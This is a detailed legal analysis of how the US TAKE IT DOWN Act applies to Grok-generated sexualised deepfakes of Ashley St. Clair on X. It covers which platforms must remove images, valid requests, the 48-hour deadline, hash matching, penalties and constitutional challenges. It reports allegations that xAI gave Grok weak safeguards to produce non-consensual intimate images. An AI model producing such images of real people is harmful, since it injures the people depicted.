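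Child-exploitation law avoids this problem. Under 18 U.S.C. 2256, an "identifiable minor" includes a recognisable person whose image as a minor someone used to create or alter the picture, so St. Clair would count despite her present age. But the picture must also appear to show sexually explicit conduct to be "child pornography", the statute's term for what many people now call child sexual abuse material. Neither a bikini nor nudity is automatically enough. The usual question would be whether the picture is a lascivious exhibition, and *Knox* and *Hillie* apply more directly here because they interpret this body of law.

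The Act's new publication offences do not apply to child pornography. Prosecutors use the existing child-exploitation laws instead, as Mondaq explains. Congress put this exception only in the criminal part of the Act, so the person shown can still use the removal process. Even without a removal request, federal law prohibits knowingly possessing or distributing such material, and online services must report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they learn of them.

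Courts are still working out how far these laws can reach when AI makes the picture. In August 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing AI-generated images of minors, after a lower court had found the law unconstitutional as applied to the defendant, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026). St. Clair's allegation differs because it concerns public posting rather than possession, and the altered images show a real person.

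### X's rules are wider

In January, X banned editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", as The Independent quotes the rule. The ban would cover the picture of St. Clair with her friends and the one with the swastikas, regardless of which body parts were visible or how she was posed, but only if Grok made them after the ban.

For images already on X, the company's zero-tolerance policy is also wider than the Act. In ordinary English, "unwanted sexual content" could easily include a fake bikini picture that a stranger requested to humiliate the woman in it.

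For the bikini pictures, St. Clair had a better argument under X's rules than she would have under the Act. But X interprets its own rules, and the FTC cannot use the removal duty to penalise a platform for leaving up a picture the Act does not cover. If the "various images" she reported were mostly bikini pictures, the finding of no violation might have been correct under the Act's definition, even if it was wrong under X's rules.

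## Which company or service must remove the images

The Act's removal duty applies to an intimate visual depiction, as the Act defines it, only if the picture is on a "covered platform". That term refers to websites, apps and online services, not the companies that run them. The distinction matters because one corporate group ran X, the Grok account on X, and a separate Grok app and website. X is clearly a covered platform, but it is much less clear whether the Grok app is one.

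### Two ways to qualify

Every covered platform must serve the public. The U.S. Congress then required that a service meet at least one of two conditions:

- It primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, such as messages, videos, images, games or audio files.
- It publishes, curates, hosts or makes available NCII in the regular course of its trade or business.

Ordinary social networks meet the first condition. The second is aimed at services that deal in NCII, whoever supplies the pictures.

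Congress excluded broadband providers and email from the removal duty. It also excluded services that consist primarily of content the provider has preselected, as long as any chat or comment function is incidental to that content or depends on it. A film-streaming service with viewer reviews would be excluded, for example. This last exclusion does not protect a service that meets the second condition, so a "revenge porn" site has the duty even if its owner selects every picture.

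The law firm Reed Smith asks what "primarily" means for a resale site whose sellers upload the content, and whether a big social network could argue that it exists primarily to sell advertising. The advertising argument looks weak for X because the definition depends on what a service provides, not how it makes money. The firm also asks whether a service that charges for membership "serves the public". X put some of Grok's image tools behind a subscription in January, but it would be hard to call a service private if anyone can pay to use it.

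According to Mondaq, the FTC has not clarified how far the definition of a covered platform extends, and the test applies to each service separately. One company can therefore run a covered platform alongside services that have no removal duty.

### Grok's posts on X

X fits the first condition because people use it mainly to post things for others to see. The FTC gives social media as an example of a covered platform in its guidance for businesses, and it also reminded X and other companies of the deadline. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor of the Act, wrote in January that it would soon require X to change, Gizmodo reported.

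Grok's posts complicate matters because the chatbot both makes and publishes the pictures. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* (2026) points out that this is unusual among chatbots. If the pictures are not "user-generated", X might argue that a law about forums for user-generated content does not cover them.

One can reasonably argue that the images are user-generated. A user picks the photo and describes the change, and, as Musk has stressed, there would be no picture without that request. People also make much ordinary user-generated content with tools a platform supplies, such as photo filters and game builders.

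Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, takes the opposite view. He told Axios that the company creates new material, and that a user's instruction does not make it the user's own. St. Clair's lawyers make a similar argument against a Section 230 defence in her complaint, which The Verge Today quotes: "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation."

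Waldman's description seems more accurate. The user types a sentence, and xAI's software generates the body. Unlike a photo filter, the software then publishes the image from its maker's own account.

The answer should not affect X's removal duty, though. Congress used the phrase "user-generated content" to define which services count as covered platforms. The removal provision applies to an intimate visual depiction "published on the covered platform" and sets no condition on who made or posted it. X is still primarily a forum for its users even if one automated account posts very often. Congress evidently expected some covered platforms to publish NCII themselves, since "publish" is the first verb in the second condition.

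Nothing in the removal part of the Act limits the duty to material posted by other people. X could argue for that limit on the grounds that notice-and-removal laws exist to deal with other people's material, which a platform may not know about, and that the Act's criminal part already covers those who knowingly publish. That is a fair account of why such laws exist, but the limit would produce a strange result. If a user copied one of Grok's pictures into a new post, X would have to remove the copy on request but could leave the original up.

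If St. Clair made a valid request today about a Grok post on X, and the image met the Act's definition, X would have to remove it whether the user or xAI legally counted as its creator.

### The Grok app and website

The Grok app and website are separate from X, with their own accounts and terms. In August 2026, a judge in California found that those terms' choice of court did not bind a Grok user with an account because he had not had clear enough notice of the terms, according to PPC Land. He had brought a privacy case, *Skaggs v. X.AI, LLC*.

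The app normally delivers pictures in a private conversation, which makes the first condition hard to meet because people in a forum see what others have contributed. The case for coverage would be stronger if the app had a public gallery or let users publish their conversations through links. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* advises AI companies to check whether they qualify if users can create, upload, store or distribute intimate AI images without the consent of the person shown. The advice is prudent, but Congress did not include creating an image in its list of activities.

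The dispute over who creates the images matters more for the app than for X. Saying that users generate them would strengthen xAI's position under Section 230 but make the app look more like a service for user-generated content. xAI could still argue that the app isn't a forum.

Someone who wants the app covered has a better argument under the second condition. Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) summarises it as applying to services "primarily designed" to publish NCII, which is narrower than the statute. Congress used "primarily" only in the first condition, so a service could do many other things and still deal in NCII in the regular course of its business.

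It is unclear how regularly a service must handle NCII to qualify. On a broad reading, a service qualifies if such images routinely pass through it. But that would cover almost every large photo-hosting service, because some users will always upload NCII, and the first condition would be largely redundant. On a narrower reading, NCII must be part of what the business offers or knowingly relies on for income. This reading fits the phrase "trade or business" better, although "host" and "make available" can describe fairly passive conduct.

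The best numbers available cover X rather than the app. Genevieve Oh, a researcher who studies deepfakes, examined 24 hours of images posted by Grok's account in early January. She identified about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 in a day, roughly a third of the account's average daily output by the New York Times's count for the same period. Many of those images would fall outside the Act's definition, as ordinary bikini pictures do. A surge that lasted a couple of weeks might also not count as the regular course of business.

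Evidence about xAI's plans could matter more than a count. Oregon and Virginia allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users, and Harrison Dupré quotes Virginia's allegation that xAI saw "a market opportunity for more profits". If the states proved this, it would be strong evidence that NCII was part of the business. Scripps News reported an allegation that xAI built a "spicy mode" to produce nudity, but that is less useful by itself because a nude picture of an invented person is not NCII. xAI replies that it designed its safeguards to refuse requests for explicit images of real people.

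Even if the app qualified, the removal duty might cover few of its pictures. The duty applies to pictures "published on" the platform, and a picture that only one user can see is probably not published in the ordinary sense. St. Clair would also have no way of knowing it existed. Once the user posted it on X or another social network, that network would have to remove it on request.

### The letters to 12 "nudify" services

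On 20 May 2026, the day after the removal duty took effect, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose tools turn a photo of a clothed person into a sexualised image. The letters are the closest the agency has come to saying whether an image generator can be a covered platform.

The FTC's template letter (2026) sets out both conditions and states that staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform. It does not state which condition the service meets or which facts led staff to that view. The alleged violation is failing to give people a way to request removal of NCII "appearing on the platform". The FTC told recipients to comply immediately and to contact it within 48 hours, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It also wrote that the letter was not a formal determination that anyone had broken the law.

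The second condition fits these services better, because they sell the sexualising of people without their consent. But a tool that only gives the picture to the customer arguably makes NCII without publishing or hosting it. The FTC may have thought that giving the customer the picture was enough to "make available" the picture, or its staff may have found public galleries on the sites. Outsiders can't check, because the agency did not publicly name the recipients, as JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* notes.

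If giving the picture to the customer is enough, the same reasoning could apply to Grok's app, which could still edit photos after X's January restrictions. xAI would answer that a nudify service has one purpose, while people use Grok for many things, including homework and coding. That difference is real but not decisive, because the second condition doesn't require NCII to be the main business. If the FTC relied on public galleries, the reasoning in its letters would apply to the Grok app only if the app had something similar.

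The letters show that the FTC is willing to treat some image generators as covered platforms, but they are weak evidence about whether it would treat a general-purpose generator the same way. The chairman's earlier reminders went to X and not to xAI, but that is also weak evidence, because the FTC listed the recipients by company without specifying which of their services it meant.

The FTC could also try to use the general ban on unfair business practices against the Grok app, even if the app had no removal duty under the Act. In a footnote to the letter, the FTC cited a 2018 case in which it alleged that disclosing people's intimate images without consent broke that ban. It added that such images can include ones made with AI.

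### Who ran X and Grok

News reports often use "xAI" to mean the whole group, which consisted of several legal entities in January 2026. SpaceX took over their parent company in February.

| Company | Role in January 2026 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| X Corp. | The company behind X and its terms of service | Remained a separate defendant in November |
| X.AI LLC | The company behind Grok's terms of service | Remained a separate defendant in November |
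| X.AI Holdings Corp. | Parent of the X and Grok businesses | Merged into X.AI Holdings LLC in February |
| SpaceX | Outside the group | Became the owner of X.AI Holdings LLC |

X and Grok came under one parent on 28 March 2025, when X.AI Holdings Corp. bought X's owner, X Holdings Corp., according to Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika*. They kept separate operating companies. X Corp., for example, relied on the terms governing X accounts in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Grok's developer has at least one more entity, X.AI Corp., which is a defendant alongside X.AI LLC in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026).

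SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated 31 January, provided for two successive mergers on 2 February. In the first, X.AI Holdings Corp. became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. In the second, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into another SpaceX subsidiary and ceased to exist. That subsidiary took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

Musk announced in May that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and become part of SpaceX, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). The brand became SpaceXAI in July. By late November, *Virginia, Oregon sue Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over deepfake nonconsensual sexual images* (Huo, 2026) used the name SpaceXSI, which Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026) spells out as SpaceX Super Intelligence.

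None of this affects whether X is a covered platform, because the definition depends on what the website does, not who owns it. Radzat-Lockwood writes on a law review's blog that the Act obliges xAI to remove the deepfakes. That works as shorthand for the corporate group, but more precisely, the duty applies to X, and X Corp. is the company most directly responsible for carrying it out.

### Whom St. Clair sued

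Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026) lists St. Clair's case under the parent company's name. A case title can leave out other defendants, and her lawyers refer to "Defendants" in the plural in her complaint. But they describe the suit as one against xAI, and the public reports do not mention X Corp. as a defendant. In July, Mealey's still identified the defendant as the holding company.

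That company ceased to exist in February, but this should not defeat her claim. Under Nevada law, which governed the mergers, the surviving company takes on the other's liabilities, and a pending lawsuit can continue.

Suing the parent has a different drawback, because owning a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent company liable for what the subsidiary does. The Supreme Court described this as a general principle in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). St. Clair would have to show that X.AI Holdings Corp. was itself involved in making or spreading the pictures, or give the court a reason to disregard the separation between the companies. The group has also acted through more than one company. X.AI LLC is the first-named plaintiff in the Texas suit against her, which Law360 lists as *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

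### Why a complaint to Grok may not count as notice to X

Under the Act, the 48-hour period starts when a covered platform receives a valid request through the process it has set up. A request about a post on X therefore has to reach X. St. Clair's public replies to Grok appeared on X's website, but she addressed them to a chatbot that another company develops. X could argue that neither those replies nor her lawyers' notice to xAI ever entered its removal process.

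This is somewhat unfair, since many people would naturally ask the account that posted a picture to delete it. The Act requires platforms to post a clear and conspicuous notice explaining how to make a request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) advises companies with several services to tell people which channel to use for each. If X hid its form while Grok kept answering removal requests with assurances, the FTC could reasonably argue that X had failed to give proper notice of its process. That argument wasn't available in January, when Gizmodo reported that neither X nor xAI had a formal system for takedown requests from the public, and that ordinary users could apparently only report a post for breaking X's rules.

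The reports that St. Clair says she sent to X would have gone to X Corp., but she sued X Corp.'s former parent. Courts do not automatically assume that one company in a group knows what another has been told. She would need to show that X's reviewers passed her reports to the parent, that they were also working for the parent, or that the companies handled such complaints together.

St. Clair has some evidence for treating X and xAI as one company. A member of X's safety team gave a sworn statement in support of xAI, which suggests that the companies cooperate at least in litigation. xAI also argues that its terms, as quoted by KEYT, cover her disputes with "xAI LLC—and xAI's affiliates". It would be a little awkward for the group to rely on that wording while insisting that a complaint to one affiliate doesn't count as a complaint to another. But companies often include affiliates in their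 contracts without becoming a single company.

Later plaintiffs have named more companies as defendants. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who says she reported images to both Grok and X, sued X.AI Corp., X.AI LLC, X.AI Holdings LLC and X Corp. on 18 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI together, according to Blair and Lewis's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). Suing the companies together makes it harder for each to say that the complaint went to another.

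St. Clair could ask for permission to add X Corp. to her case. Doing so might have led to a transfer to Texas, because X Corp. used X's terms to move the *Trupia* case there without opposition. That risk matters less now that the New York court has ordered her case transferred to Texas anyway.

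## What a valid request contains and what must happen within 48 hours

A removal request has to reach the right platform, and it also has to contain the right things. The U.S. Congress listed four, all of them in writing:

- a physical or electronic signature
- identification of the image, with enough information for the platform to find it
- a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that helps the platform determine this
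- contact details

### What each element demands

The signature is the easiest requirement to meet. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't define an electronic signature, but the general federal law, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, accepts any electronic symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. A typed name at the end of a form should be enough, and the person doesn't have to swear an oath or send a copy of a passport.

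Identifying the image could be harder for someone in St. Clair's position, because Grok's account was posting close to half a million images a day in early January. A reviewer could find the image from a link to the post, but not from a description like "the picture Grok made of me last weekend." The Act does not require a link, so a screenshot showing the account name and time of posting might also be enough. A request to delete "every fake of me" almost certainly would not be, because X would have to find the pictures itself.

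For the statement about consent, St. Clair could write that the picture is fake and that she never agreed to its publication. She has to believe this but does not have to prove it. The platform can use her contact details to ask questions and report the result, and an email address should be enough.

Some platforms ask for more than the Act requires. Discord tells people that the law requires their report to include the depicted person's legal name, their country of residence and a description of the content, among other things, but the Act does not mention a country of residence. A platform would have trouble justifying the rejection of a request only because that field was blank.

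### Whether a complete form is enough

The Act refers to a "valid removal request" without saying what makes one valid. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two reasonable readings. A request might be valid as soon as it contains the four elements, even if the platform hasn't verified its claims. Or it might be valid only if the picture is NCII, in which case the platform has to judge whether it is before removing it.

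Congress listed what a request "shall include" and set no other test of validity, which favours the view that a request is valid if it contains everything on the list. But the person filing must include any relevant information that helps the platform "determine" that she did not consent, which suggests that the platform has some role in judging consent.

The choice between the two readings makes little difference for most deepfakes. If a stranger publicly asked Grok to undress St. Clair, the thread is good evidence that she did not consent. An ordinary bikini picture falls outside the Act even if the form is complete, because the duty is to remove "the intimate visual depiction". The readings lead to different results when consent is disputed, for example when a performer sold a video and later says that the buyer had no right to repost it. Even then, the platform must finish its enquiries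 within 48 hours, because the Act has no provision for pausing the deadline.

### Filing for someone else and finding the form

The person shown can file a request, and so can "an authorized person acting on behalf of such individual". Congress did not specify how someone becomes authorised or require proof. A lawyer clearly qualifies, and a friend with permission should too. The FTC similarly accepts complaints about platforms from anyone who has the depicted person's permission. But a follower who reports a fake of St. Clair without her authorisation does not trigger the 48-hour deadline, even if the violation is obvious.

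Each platform must post an easy-to-read, plain-language notice about its process that explains what the platform must do and how to file a request. The notice can be on another page if the platform links to it prominently.

The FTC's guidance for businesses also recommends letting people file directly from the photo or video, giving each request a number, and explaining any refusal to remove something. Most of this is advice, so a platform that gave no reference numbers would not necessarily break the law. But the numbers would help a great deal in a dispute like St. Clair's, where the public record does not show which images she reported or when.

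The FTC also reminds platforms that people without an account have the same protection. Branum (2025), who works on free expression at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that victims should also be able to file without reopening the image. That is sensible, but the form must still collect enough information to locate the picture.

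### X's request form

X now has a separate route for these requests. According to X's *US Take It Down Act*, a user opens the menu on the post, chooses "Private or Non-Consensual Content" and then "Report content under the US Take It Down Act", and completes a form. Anyone, with or without an account, can also file through a form in X's Help Center. X promises to remove "violative" images as soon as possible and within 48 hours of receiving a valid report, and to tell the person who filed it the outcome.

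The word "violative" suggests that X reviews each reported picture instead of removing it automatically. On the same page, X says it prohibits real and AI-made images that show an identifiable person in "an intimate or sexual context" without consent. Like X's zero-tolerance policy, that description is broader than the Act's and could cover some bikini pictures.

Like X's ordinary reporting system, the Take It Down form starts from a post, a profile or a direct message, but it comes with a 48-hour deadline for valid requests. X's *Report abusive behavior* says only that the company "may take action" on a reported threat.

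X had a reporting option in place on time. Indicator checked the reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May for its article *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. It found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store, though some were hard to find and Bluesky appeared to require people to log in. The review did not test whether platforms removed anything after someone used the forms.

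### How her January reports would fare today

The removal duty did not apply in January, but the table checks whether St. Clair's three kinds of report would meet the rules that apply now. It is based on her account and her lawyers' description, so several answers could change if the messages themselves became public.

| Requirement | Public reply to Grok | Ordinary report on X | Lawyers' notice to xAI |
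|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Doubtful, since it carried only her username | Doubtful, unless the form asked for one | Probably |
| Image identified | Yes, for the post she was answering | Probably, if she reported each post | Apparently not |
| Statement about consent | Yes, in substance | Depends on what she selected or wrote | Probably |
| Contact details | Only her X account | Yes, since she says X emailed her | Yes, through her lawyers |
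| Sent through X's process | No | Only if she chose the Take It Down option | No |

Her public reply said that she did not consent, and it appeared directly beneath the picture, so X should have had little trouble finding the image. The weak points are the signature and the way she submitted the request. A court might accept a username as a signature if she meant it as one, but few people think they are signing a document when they post a reply.

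The ordinary report comes closest to a valid request, because X would have known which post she meant and how to reach her. Today she would need to pick the right option from the menu, and someone who is upset could easily choose "adult content" or "harassment" instead. X could then argue that the 48 hours never began. The FTC could respond that the Act requires platforms to "reasonably comply", so a platform that receives all four elements through the wrong menu option should move the report to the right queue. No court appears to have decided this question.

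St. Clair's lawyers could sign a removal request for her, but their formal notice apparently did not list the posts, which made it a poor request. A lawyer acting for her now should file X's form for the images, with a link to each, and keep a dated copy. The lawyer could then send a letter to the company.

### When the clock starts

The 48 hours run from receipt of the request, regardless of when a reviewer first opens it or how long the image has been online. The Act makes no exception for weekends or holidays, so a platform that receives a valid request on Friday evening must remove the image by Sunday evening.

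The platform must act "as soon as possible", and within 48 hours at most. Suppose X's reviewer confirms within an hour that a picture is a fake nude, but X leaves it up until the next day because the deadline hasn't passed. X would arguably have broken the Act despite meeting the deadline. But outsiders would rarely know when the reviewer made the decision, so the "as soon as possible" requirement is hard to enforce. The FTC's September alert to the public, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), uses the simpler 48-hour test, telling people to report a platform that has neither removed the image nor replied by then.

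### Hiding an image is not removing it

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that X hid reported images only from her. A platform that did this after a valid request would not have removed the images in the ordinary sense, and the breach would be hard to discover.

Blocking an image for everyone while keeping a copy on the company's servers seems to be enough, because an image that nobody can open is no longer published, and a platform may need to keep a copy as evidence for the police. A strict reader could disagree, since Congress mentioned both the "disabling of access to" material and its "removal" in the immunity provision but used only "remove" in the deadline provision. Blocking the image only for viewers in the United States would be harder to defend, since it would remain on the platform and anyone with a foreign connection could still open it.

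### Identical copies and image fingerprints

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The person who filed does not have to report each copy. Orrick notes that nobody yet knows what counts as reasonable efforts. The FTC's guidance is stricter than the statute in places. In it, the FTC tells platforms without qualification that they "must find and remove these copies". A company that searched properly and missed one would have a good defense under the statute's "reasonable efforts" standard.

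"Known" is also ambiguous. It makes more sense to read the phrase as covering all copies of a reported image, or at least those that a sensible search would find. If it covered only copies whose location the platform already knew, the platform would have nothing to "identify".

Platforms usually search for copies of an image by hashing, which turns the image into a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint. They compare the reported image's fingerprint with those of other images on the service. The choice between the two main types of hashing affects which images the platform finds.

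Exact copies of a picture file have the same cryptographic hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. Comparing hashes gives almost no false matches. It also misses many copies, because social networks commonly compress uploaded pictures, so a saved and reposted picture is often a slightly different file.

A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, shrinks a grey version of the image and measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark. It records a 1 for each measurement above the middle value and a 0 for each one below, which produces a 256-digit hash. The hashes of two unrelated pictures will differ in about half of their digits. A resized copy will differ from the original in only a few, and platforms commonly treat 31 or fewer differences as a match.

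A court would probably treat a resized or slightly compressed picture as an "identical" copy. A platform could argue that the word covers only an exact copy of the file, but then anyone could defeat the rule by saving the picture and posting it again. It is less certain whether a heavily cropped version or one with a new caption would count.

Hashing can also stop an image from coming back. The FTC recommends StopNCII.org, a free service that creates a fingerprint, or hash, of the image on the person's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can then block matching uploads. The agency encourages platforms to use hashing this way, but the Act's deadline covers copies that the platform can find within 48 hours of the request. If someone uploads the same picture a month later, it is safest to file again.

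### Why a new variant needs a new request

Image generators start from random noise, so the same instruction can produce a different picture each time. If a user asks Grok twice to undress St. Clair in the same photo, the two results might have different bodies, lighting or backgrounds. Neither is a copy of the other, so a valid request to remove one does not oblige X to remove the other, even if X could easily find it.

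Better matching would not solve this problem. Grok edits existing photos, and two edits of the same photo may share most of the picture, so a perceptual hash might well match them. But it might also match the original, in which St. Clair was fully dressed. A platform that automatically removed every match could delete her original photos along with the fakes, so a person or other software has to check what changed.

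Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who studies AI-generated abuse, writes in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that victims may struggle to keep up with a tool that can quickly make many distinct images, since they or their agents have to request each removal. She also thinks requiring these requests may be the only way for a platform to be sure that an image is not lawful pornography made with consent. That is a fair point about pictures of strangers. It is less persuasive when the platform has already confirmed ten fakes of the same woman from the same account, but Congress did not write a rule for that situation.

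### A worked example

Suppose St. Clair finds ten fake nudes of herself in posts by Grok's account. She files a valid request for all ten, and X receives it at 9:00 on Monday 1 June 2026. X has to remove them as soon as possible, and by 9:00 on Wednesday 3 June at the latest. If another user had reposted one of them over the weekend, X would have to make reasonable efforts to find that copy by the same deadline.

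Suppose a user gets Grok to make an eleventh picture on Thursday 4 June. It isn't a copy of the first ten, so St. Clair has to file a new request. If X receives it at 15:00 that day, X must remove the picture by 15:00 on Saturday.

Suppose X leaves the first ten images up for seven days, roughly the period St. Clair alleges in her lawsuit, and removes them at 9:00 on Monday 8 June. That is 168 hours after the request and 120 hours past the deadline. She could have complained to the FTC from the morning of Wednesday 3 June. The FTC accepts up to five images in each complaint, so she would have needed two complaints.

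The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, but the Act does not say what one violation is. The total depends heavily on the unit:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole request | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each image | 10 | $530,880 |
| Each image on each day after the deadline | 50 | $2,654,400 |
| Each view after the deadline, at 100 views per image | 1,000 | $53,088,000 |

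Counting violations by image is the most natural approach, because the duty is to remove "the intimate visual depiction". There is also a good argument for counting by day. The Federal Trade Commission Act treats each day of a continuing failure to comply with a rule as a separate violation, and the penalties for breaking such rules also apply to the removal duty. The law firm Reed Smith raises the possibility of counting every impression, meaning each time the image appears on someone's screen. It notes that the numbers could then be "staggering" for a large platform, which may be a reason for a court to reject that method.

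All of these figures are maximums. A judge would consider factors such as how blameworthy the company was and whether it had broken the rules before. If three of the ten images turned out to be ordinary bikini pictures, the maximum at one violation per image would drop to $371,616.

### Why critics expect too much removal

A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but very little if it removes a lawful one, because of the immunity for good-faith removals. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that the result is pressure to "just remove it, remove it, remove it".

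The immunity is narrower than critics sometimes suggest because, as ZwillGen observes, it requires some basis for thinking the publication was unlawful. It therefore offers the most certainty in the easiest cases, and a platform that deleted everything without looking might not qualify. But Section 230 already gave platforms broad protection for removing material in good faith, and their terms of service usually let them delete almost anything, so users whose posts disappeared had few legal options even before the Act. The Act's penalty for leaving an image up is a larger change than its immunity for taking one down.

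Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law on removing copyright-infringing material, a user can send a counter-notice asking the platform to restore a post, and someone who knowingly makes a false copyright claim can be liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. A person can falsely claim to be the woman in a consensual video, or her agent, and the platform has 48 hours to check.

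Before Congress passed the bill, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that small sites would not have time to check claims and that lawful satire, journalism and political speech could disappear. It also warned that services with end-to-end encryption might receive requests they cannot carry out, because they cannot see what their users send. Some might abandon encryption to avoid penalties.

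Both the criminal and removal parts of the Act use the same definition of an intimate visual depiction, although EFF said the removal provision covers a much broader category, potentially any intimate or sexual image. But EFF is right that the removal duty reaches further in practice, because it lacks limits that Congress put in the criminal part. One such limit requires prosecutors to show that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern. A newspaper might therefore lawfully post an authentic explicit image that exposed a politician's misconduct, and the post could still be subject to removal.

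Critics also worry about who will use the law. President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too." The Act would not cover ordinary criticism of him, because it applies only to intimate images, but a platform in a hurry might remove material the Act does not cover. Pfefferkorn is more concerned that people who dislike sex workers and transgender people could file false requests to remove their consensual images.

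These concerns carry little weight for the most explicit images St. Clair describes. She is a political commentator, and people are free to mock her, but a realistic fake nude adds little to any argument about her politics. The maker of the swastika bikini image could more plausibly claim a political message, but the removal duty probably does not cover that image anyway.

### The First Amendment

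Laws that target speech because of its subject normally face strict scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). The government must then prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts have said that the First Amendment likely bars laws that make platforms remove content because of its subject matter or viewpoint. The removal duty applies to images because of what they show, so a platform would have a serious argument for strict scrutiny.

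The definition of a covered platform could also face a legal challenge. The Congressional Research Service describes a ruling against a Virginia law that exempted sites whose content was "preselected by the provider". The trial court thought the exemption favoured the provider's speech over users' speech. Congress used nearly the same phrase in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Appeals courts have been more tolerant of some other definitions. In 2025 the Eleventh Circuit treated a Florida law's definition of social media as neutral because it referred to a form of expression, not a subject.

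The government would also have good arguments for the removal duty. It has a strong interest in protecting people from having sexual images of them published without consent, and the list of what counts as intimate is short. In *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the Vermont Supreme Court upheld a state law against publishing such images even under strict scrutiny. But that was a criminal law, so a court hears both sides before punishing anyone. The removal duty makes a platform take an image down before any judge has seen it, and a court might want stronger safeguards against mistakes.

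A challenger would also have to decide how much of the law to challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made it difficult to strike down a whole platform law without a detailed record of how it works across different services. A challenge to one mistaken removal might be easier to win but would leave the rest of the duty in place. X would be poorly placed to bring either kind of challenge over a confirmed fake nude.

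The duty to look for copies also raises a Fourth Amendment question, because a company that searches on the government's orders may become the government's agent and be bound by the amendment's limits on searches. Pfefferkorn has doubts about the duty and compares it with the federal law on child sexual abuse material, which requires platforms to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search. Looking for copies of one reported picture is a much smaller search than scanning everything for unlawful content, but it often uses the same technology.

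### Supporters' replies and the evidence since May

Supporters give more weight to the harm done while a platform decides. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the sponsors argue that these images can ruin lives and that victims deserve to have them removed quickly. A counter-notice procedure that restored a picture during a dispute would expose the person to the same harm again. Jane Doe's account of how long X took to remove the fake of her, if true, supports a short deadline.

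Meta told Indicator that it supports the Act and had been complying for several months before the deadline. Despite her objections, Pfefferkorn accepts that the removal duty could do a lot of good. Her research suggests that victims fear their images will come up whenever someone searches for their name, and removal might ease that fear.

There is little evidence on how the law works in practice. *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (Axios, 2026) reported that advocates expected someone would have to take companies to court before they complied properly. Pfefferkorn asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how often they restore a picture, none of which the Act requires. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether false requests are common or whether platforms are ignoring real ones.

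The best evidence about X predates the deadline. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) describes research in which X removed AI-generated nude images far more quickly when reports relied on copyright law than when they relied on its own nudity policy. This suggests that X can act quickly when the law gives it a reason to, and supporters hope the 48-hour deadline will give it one. But under copyright law, the owners of the images can sue the platform, while enforcement of the removal duty depends on the FTC. Pfefferkorn expects the agency to go easier on companies close to the administration, particularly X.

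## What the Act required in January 2026 and who can enforce it

The Act's removal requirements did not yet bind X when St. Clair reported her images in early January 2026. Congress gave platforms until 19 May 2026, a year after the Act became law, to set up a process for removal requests. The 48-hour deadline applies only to valid requests made through that process. X had no such process in January and did not yet need one, so St. Clair's reports could not have triggered the deadline.

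The Act gave platforms one year to set up a removal process but set no separate start date for the 48-hour deadline. Read literally, the Act required a platform that opened its process early to meet the deadline early too. The FTC treats 19 May 2026 as the date for both obligations, which makes more sense because Congress is unlikely to have wanted to penalise platforms for preparing early. Under either reading, the deadline did not apply to St. Clair's January reports.

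The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2026) suggested on 7 January that X may have violated the Act by failing to remove images, but the removal duty did not take effect until four months later. A group of state attorneys general recognised that the duty was not yet in force. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Demands Action from xAI* (2026), they urged the company to honour removal requests and noted that federal law would soon require it to do so.

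The lack of a legal duty doesn't explain why the images stayed up. X was free to remove them, its own rules already banned non-consensual nudity, and it had known about the coming deadline for more than seven months.

### Old images and new requests

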